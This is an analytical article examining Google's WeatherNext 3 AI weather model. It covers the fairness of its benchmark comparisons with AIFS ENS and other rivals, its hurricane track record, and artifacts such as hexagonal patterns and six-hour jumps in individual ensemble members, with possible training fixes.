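The surface comparison is less fair to AIFS ENS. Google scored both models against HRES-fc0 on the 0.1° grid, the data WeatherNext 3 had learned to predict, and interpolated the AIFS ENS forecasts from 0.25°. Scoring only at points that both grids share removed part of the disadvantage for WeatherNext 2, but it barely helped AIFS ENS, whose starting values differ from HRES-fc0 even at those points.

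Google therefore also scored AIFS ENS against that model's own starting state at 0.25°. This reduced AIFS ENS's error (CRPS) substantially, so part of WeatherNext 3's surface lead came from the reference used for scoring. WeatherNext 3 still scored better for "the majority of variables and lead times", but in some cases its lead disappeared. Google did not run this check for sunlight.

The station results avoid the problem because neither model supplies the reference. But, as in the 2024 test, Google adjusted the rival temperature forecasts only for height, without statistical correction. The wind results, which show a 5% gain, compare the underlying forecasts more equally because Google trained neither WeatherNext model on station winds. However, WeatherNext 3 had a finer surface grid than AIFS ENS in this test.

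AIFS ENS may soon offer hourly forecasts. A model that fills in its hourly values had recently come out when Google ran the test, but Google left out those forecasts because they were not yet readily available.

### One summer and one software upgrade

Google had little freedom to pick a test period that favoured its model, because the training data ended on 30 June and the last 15-day forecast in the test ended on 26 August, eight days before the announcement. But the test covers only one season in each hemisphere. Most weather stations are in the Northern Hemisphere, so the station scores mostly measure summer forecasts. They provide little evidence of how well the model predicts snow, winter fog or the cold air that collects in valleys on clear winter nights, where a station-trained forecast could be especially useful.

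Six weeks is also short for noisy quantities such as rain. Suppose a wind farm compares two models at its own site. One has a 5% lower error on average, but the daily difference varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. After $n$ independent days, the uncertainty in the average difference is

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ percentage points.}$$

After 42 days it is 4.6 points, almost as large as the gain. The farm would need 144 days to reduce it to half the gain, and longer in practice, because the weather on consecutive days is related.

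Global upper-air averages are much steadier than scores against US radar because they combine many separate weather systems every day. A consistent 10% lead across all variables is therefore unlikely to be luck. The radar covers a small part of the globe, and summer rain there often comes from scattered thunderstorms, so the radar scores depend much more on which six weeks were tested.

ECMWF's software upgrade on 12 May also complicates the comparison with WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2 had trained on some data from the new software, but WeatherNext 2 had not, under either of the two cut-off dates the paper gives for it.

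A customer who switches models today gains from both the newer training data and the better design. The 2024 test measures the design better because both models had the same training cut-off in that test. The upgrade does not appear to have badly damaged WeatherNext 2's wind forecasts, since WeatherNext 3's lead at the stations was about 5% in both tests. Google could settle the question by briefly training WeatherNext 2 on the new data and repeating the comparison.

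### Brightband's leaderboard

Brightband's Operational WeatherBench is a public website that ranks AI and physics-based models on their live forecasts. Brightband scores the models daily with standard error measures and provides an open toolkit. Google Research's similarly named WeatherBench 2 mainly compares models on past years.

Google cites Brightband's scores as independent evidence that WeatherNext 3 is "the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date". Google does not report the scores themselves or their date, variables or lead times, so readers cannot tell how large WeatherNext 3's lead was or whether it still holds. Ranking models by forecast error also does not measure which is the most "advanced".

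Google also does not specify whether the ranking covers the features that distinguish WeatherNext 3. A ranking on a 0.25° grid would not test the 5 km temperatures, and one using only the main daily runs would not test the hourly starts. A ranking against an analysis would give little information about rain. The AIFS ENS comparison shows that the choice of reference alone can change a surface score substantially, so "most accurate" needs at least a named variable and reference.

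Brightband is a separate company from Google. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that it had raised $10 million from investors led by Prelude Ventures. It planned to build a paid forecasting product and an open-source AI model trained on raw observations. It therefore has a commercial interest in AI forecasting and may compete with Google, whose forecasts it scores.

Brightband is also linked to Google through its co-founder and chief executive, Julian Green, who used to work there. According to INSEAD's *Julian Green (MBA'98J)*, a profile by Green's former business school, Google bought one of Green's earlier companies, and Green later became a director at Google X, its laboratory for experimental projects.

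*WeatherNext 3* acknowledges Green and three other people whose names appear on Brightband's team page: Daniel Rothenberg, the head of data and weather; Ryan Keisler, the chief scientist; and Hans Mohrmann, a data engineer. The paper does not describe their contributions. They may only have helped to set up the live scoring or commented on a draft, but the two companies were evidently in contact before the launch.

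None of this suggests Brightband favours Google. An outside company that scores every model by the same published method is more credible than a developer that scores its own. But Google runs WeatherNext 3, so the forecasts Brightband scores presumably come from Google. The strongest safeguard would be for Brightband to store each forecast when it arrives and let others repeat the scoring. The open toolkit helps others do this if they can also get the forecasts.

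### Other leaderboards and a rival claim

A newer public ranking does not include WeatherNext. *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026) describes a website from the company VIDRAFT that compares nine forecasting systems, including AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model. The site scores forecasts of daily high and low temperatures, maximum wind and total rain for 24 cities, one to seven days ahead. VIDRAFT's own system, which combines forecasts from other models, is one of the nine.

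VIDRAFT scores all the models on the same set of cases, so a model cannot benefit from missing forecasts on difficult days. But it compares forecasts with ERA5 rather than with measurements in the cities, so adding WeatherNext 3 to this ranking would be a poor test of its temperature forecasts, which were trained on station data.

The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) is developing BEACON, a benchmark for insurers and others who base decisions on forecasts. Before WeatherNext 3 came out, NSF NCAR argued that no independent benchmark showed which AI models were good enough for such decisions. BEACON is meant to compare AI models with established physics-based systems on measures that matter to these users. For example, an insurer may care more about a few damaging storms than about average error over a year.

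WindBorne also claims to have the best model. Its *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* (2026) reports errors up to 32% lower than those of AIFS ENS between July 2025 and March 2026. This figure is not comparable with Google's 10%, because WindBorne gives its largest improvement and scores only the ensemble average, while Google gives an average improvement and scores the whole ensemble. WindBorne's test also ended before AIFS ENS v2 went into service, so WindBorne presumably compared its model with the older version.

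WindBorne adds that its 2 m temperature forecast for four and a half days ahead is as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based forecast for one day ahead. This gap probably comes partly from local errors that the physics-based forecast has from the start and that a model can learn to correct. The gap doesn't mean that WeatherMesh can predict the movement of weather systems three and a half days further ahead. A live comparison of WeatherMesh 6 and WeatherNext 3 against the same reference would be far more useful than either company's claim.

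There is still little outside evidence about WeatherNext 3 itself, which has been public for only three months and has not yet been through a northern winter. For energy companies, the most relevant warning is still Shah and colleagues' finding that a locally corrected US model predicted wind much better.

### The 2026 hurricane season

Google's cyclone forecasts have a longer public record. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports scores up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google's forecasts had lower track errors than those of every other publicly available model in the comparison. Their five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than the NHC official forecast's.

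Lowry does not specify which version produced the scores, but most of this success must be due to WeatherNext 2. For Franklin to check a five-day forecast by 6 September, it had to start by 1 September, two days before Google announced WeatherNext 3. Unless Google had switched versions early, the 30% lead is evidence for the cyclone method that both models share, not for the changes in WeatherNext 3.

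By 8 July the Atlantic had produced only one named storm, and forecasters expected a season well below normal (Turner, 2026, *Atlantic basin hurricane season now envisioned 'well below normal'*). The combined scores may therefore depend heavily on the Pacific, where Google's model had its clearest lead over NHC in 2025.

Google's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's. The most accurate came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their recent errors. Lowry notes that Franklin's comparison leaves out both ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model. The AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but badly underestimated storm strength, with larger intensity errors than a simple forecast based on past averages.

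In August, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut those intensity errors to a third of their previous size in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single AI forecast, not to the ensemble. If it works as well in live use, ECMWF could become a much stronger rival to Google in cyclone forecasting.

Google's model had much smaller track errors than NHC for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, but its early forecasts changed far more from one run to the next. Average track errors may not reveal this weakness. NHC changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because emergency managers cannot easily reverse an evacuation every time a new run shifts the predicted track.

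## Faults visible in single forecasts

Most of the scores so far compare the ensemble with a reference at one place and time. A good score on such a measure doesn't guarantee that any single forecast in the ensemble looks like real weather. WeatherNext 3's individual forecasts can contain hexagonal patterns, jumps every six hours, and temperatures that are too high or too low over the whole globe.

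### What a score at each point leaves out

Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain. Both get rain 50% of the time if they always share the same weather, but only 25% of the time if their weather is independent. The table shows a four-member ensemble for each case.

| Member | Rain in the two towns, shared weather | Rain in the two towns, independent weather |
|---|---|---|
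| 1 | 10 mm and 10 mm | 10 mm and 10 mm |
| 2 | 10 mm and 10 mm | 10 mm and 0 mm |
| 3 | 0 mm and 0 mm | 0 mm and 10 mm |
| 4 | 0 mm and 0 mm | 0 mm and 0 mm |

In both ensembles, two of the four members predict rain in each town, so the CRPS for each town is 2.5 mm whether it rains there or not. Town-by-town scores therefore can't show which ensemble is right. The difference matters for a river that drains both towns, because the first ensemble gives twice the chance of 10 mm falling on both.

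*FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on another AI ensemble model, gives a more extreme example, in which the members of a perfect ensemble are shuffled separately at every point on the map. Each point keeps the same set of values and therefore the same CRPS, but the maps no longer have realistic spatial patterns.

Google trains WeatherNext 3 mainly on such point-by-point scores. Its members still look mostly realistic, probably because they use a short noise vector for the whole map.

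### Hexagonal patterns

Almost every node of the network's internal mesh has six neighbours, so the area closest to it is a hexagon about 120 km across. *WeatherNext 3* reports that these hexagons are visible to some degree in most variables and are worst in the rain and station outputs. Google's example map of hourly rain uses a colour scale that stops at 1 mm to make the hexagons easy to see, so they would be less obvious on an ordinary rain map.

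WeatherNext 2 already had this fault. Alet and colleagues found honeycomb patterns in its forecasts, mainly in high-altitude humidity. GraphCast had similar problems in a few variables. In WeatherNext 2, smoother variables such as geopotential also had some false detail at wavelengths near 100 km, about the distance between rows of mesh nodes. This detail was too weak to see on a map.

Google attributes the hexagonal patterns to point-by-point training. One ensemble member can be too wet at the centre of each hexagon and too dry at the edges, as long as other members balance it and the probabilities at each point are correct. This explains why training doesn't remove the hexagons, but not why they appear.

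Alet and colleagues suspected that the noise vector caused the fault. Because the vector has only 32 random numbers, the network may link nearby points that should vary separately. They suggested that a slightly longer vector might help. *WeatherNext 3* still calls the vector "low-dimensional" and doesn't give its length.

They also noticed that the worst-affected variables had low weights in training. Low weights can't be the main cause in WeatherNext 3, because station temperature and PARDIG rain have much higher weights there than most other surface variables.

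The hexagons are stronger in the PARDIG-trained rain forecast than in the IMERG-trained one. Google believes this is because PARDIG has a sharper distribution of rain amounts, which improves the forecast overall but makes faults in single members easier to see.

### Six-hour jumps and global temperature errors

Each six-hour step has its own noise vector, so in a forecast that starts at 00 UTC, the vector changes between 06 and 07 UTC, between 12 and 13 UTC, and so on. In Google's example from 1 July 2026, the station-head temperatures of single members jump sharply between 12 and 13 UTC.

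The hourly temperatures that the network learned from ECMWF data have no noticeable jumps. The network predicts them as changes from its latest temperature, so a new noise vector affects only the change. The station head instead calculates each temperature from scratch.

Both satellite-trained rain forecasts also jump to some degree, even though the network can use its own earlier rain predictions as input. Google doesn't explain why. Perhaps the network learned to make little use of that input because Google usually hid it in training.

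The global temperature error also comes from the noise vector, which is the same for the whole planet. The station head can produce part of the required spread at each station by making one member warmer everywhere and another colder everywhere. In reality, temperature errors in Peru and Poland are almost unrelated, but a score computed station by station doesn't penalize a forecast for linking them.

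The error changes with each new noise vector, which adds to the jumps. If a member is 0.6 °C too warm worldwide until 12 UTC and 0.4 °C too cold from 13 UTC, it has a false drop of 1 °C between those hours. Google doesn't give the typical size of these errors.

Of these faults, Google reports only the hexagons for WeatherNext 2. That model had no station head, and its six-hour rain totals couldn't show a jump from one hour to the next.

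### How far medians and percentiles help

Google replies that statistics for each separate place and hour, such as medians and other percentiles, are "largely artifact-free" outside Antarctica. If some members are too warm at a given place and hour, others are too cold, so the 64 values can still have a realistic range. In Google's example, the median and 90th percentile of station temperature change fairly smoothly across the six-hour boundary.

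This is a good answer for someone who wants the chance of frost in one place at 06 UTC. If 16 of the 64 members are below zero, the chance is 25%, and it doesn't matter which 16 they are.

The chance of frost at any time during the night is harder, because it depends on how each member changes from hour to hour. Suppose the chance is 25% at 06 UTC and 25% at 07 UTC, and in reality a frost at one hour always means a frost at the other. The chance of frost in at least one of the two hours is then also 25%. If the new noise vector made the two hours completely independent, the ensemble would give

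$$1 - 0.75^2 \approx 44\%.$$

The real error should be smaller because both hours depend on the same underlying weather in each member. But a fruit grower who counts the members with frost at any hour will tend to overestimate the risk. Counting members that cool by more than 3 °C in an hour could be even more misleading if one of the hours crosses a boundary.

Questions about many places at once have a similar problem. Suppose an energy company needs the average temperature of 100 widely scattered towns. The forecast for each town has a spread of 1.5 °C, and the errors are independent, so the average should have a spread of only 0.15 °C. If 0.5 °C of each town's spread comes from an error that a member makes everywhere, the spread of the average is instead

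$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{1.5^2 - 0.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.52\ \text{°C}.$$

The forecast for each town is as good as before, but the ensemble makes the average look more than three times as uncertain as it is.

For rain, the hexagons remain visible even in some statistics calculated separately for each place, such as the ensemble mean. They are less noticeable in the median. Suppose 6 of 64 members predict 5 mm at the centre of a hexagon, 4 predict 5 mm at its edge, and the rest predict no rain. The mean is 0.47 mm at the centre and 0.31 mm at the edge, while the median is zero at both. The chance of 5 mm is 9% at the centre and 6% at the edge, so the hexagons can appear in the probabilities even when they don't appear in the median.

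Averaging 64 members reduces a pattern that varies randomly between them to about an eighth of its strength, so part of the pattern in the mean may be left over from single members. A map of rain probabilities could help settle this, but Google's published examples don't include one, though its user guide lists both the ensemble mean and probabilities of exceeding a threshold among the statistics that keep the forecasts "widely usable".

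### Rain scores pooled over areas

Pooled scoring tests some of the relationships between forecast values at different places. For every ensemble member and for the reference data, Google replaces the value at each grid point with the average or maximum over a patch around it, then calculates the CRPS as usual.

In the two-town example, the average rainfall across the towns in the four members is 10, 10, 0 and 0 mm with shared weather, and 10, 5, 5 and 0 mm with independent weather. If the towns actually share their weather, the first ensemble scores 2.5 mm and the second about 3.1 mm. The pooled score therefore distinguishes two ensembles that had the same town-by-town scores.

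Google pooled six-hour rain over patches of increasing size and compared the PARDIG-trained forecast with ECMWF's ENS, using IMERG as the reference. It found no systematic loss of skill as the patches grew. This supports using the PARDIG-trained forecast for total rain over a large river basin, which is the use Google has in mind when it mentions flood forecasting.

This is an easy test, though, because it compares WeatherNext 3 with ENS and uses IMERG as the reference. ENS has too much light rain compared with IMERG, and averaging over a patch doesn't remove that excess, so WeatherNext 3 could still score better than ENS even if its rain patterns were somewhat unrealistic. A pooled comparison with WeatherNext 2 against US radar would be more demanding, but *WeatherNext 3* doesn't report one.

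The test also can't detect the six-hour jumps, because each six-hour total comes from a single network step. WeatherNext 3 also did well on the 24-hour totals in the rain gauge test, which combine four steps, but a daily total shows little about when the rain fell during the day. Averaging over patches much larger than a hexagon also removes most of the hexagonal pattern. Google reports no pooled test of the station-head temperatures, where all three faults occur.

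Alet and colleagues ran a broader pooled test of WeatherNext 2, covering many variables. The model's CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's for patch averages and 7.5% lower for patch maximums, though the advantage shrank at longer lead times. GenCast was a strong baseline for this test because it was trained to predict whole maps rather than separate points. The result is good evidence for the basic design that both WeatherNext models share, but it doesn't cover the station head.

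In an independent test, Shah and colleagues checked how well WeatherNext 3 predicts the temperature difference between US weather stations up to 3 km apart. The correlation with the observed differences was 0.24 for the ensemble mean and 0.22 for single members, so the members kept nearly all of the small amount of local detail in the mean. But for a statistical correction that drew random values separately for each station, the correlation fell from 0.56 for the mean to 0.24 for single members.

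This suggests that WeatherNext 3's members don't add much false variation over very short distances. However, the stations in each pair are much closer together than mesh nodes are. An error that is the same everywhere also cancels out when one station's temperature is subtracted from the other's. The test therefore has little bearing on any of the three faults.

### Attempted and possible remedies

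Google used its global-average score to correct worldwide errors in rain and cloud cover. It did not use the score for station temperature, because it made the hexagons in those forecasts worse.

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) describes an ECMWF training score that splits each map into broad and fine patterns and scores them separately. This made small-scale variation more realistic without reducing forecast skill, and the version of AIFS ENS now in service uses it.

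*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares twelve training scores on a small version of ECMWF's model. Ordinary CRPS controlled small-scale variation poorly, while every score that accounted for the size of patterns made the maps more realistic. The weight given to each pattern size mattered at least as much as the choice of formula.

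One of the more successful versions also scored the differences between neighbouring points. In the two-town example with shared weather, the true difference is always zero. The first ensemble gets a perfect score of 0 on this difference, and the second scores 1.25 mm.

This method may suit the station head because it needs only a list of neighbours, not a regular grid. Lang and colleagues suggest extending such scores to neighbouring times, which could penalize the six-hour jumps. But they tested only grids of about 100 km and warn that the results may differ at higher resolution.

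Other developers score the strength of waves of different sizes. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that this kept training stable even with many more random numbers. Google could perhaps combine this score with the longer noise vector that Alet and colleagues suggested.

As of early September, Google's release notes list no fix for any of the three faults. Users who need whole members could try an established statistical method called ensemble copula coupling. For each place and hour, they would sort the station head's 64 temperatures and assign them to members in the same order as in the smoother 0.1° forecast, so the member that is warmest in that forecast gets the warmest station-head value.

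This leaves the odds at each place and hour unchanged, but takes the relationships between values at different places and hours from a forecast without noticeable jumps. It would probably work poorly in the first few hours, when the 0.1° members are still almost identical and their order means little. It also requires all 64 members, which Google publishes only through its cloud storage.
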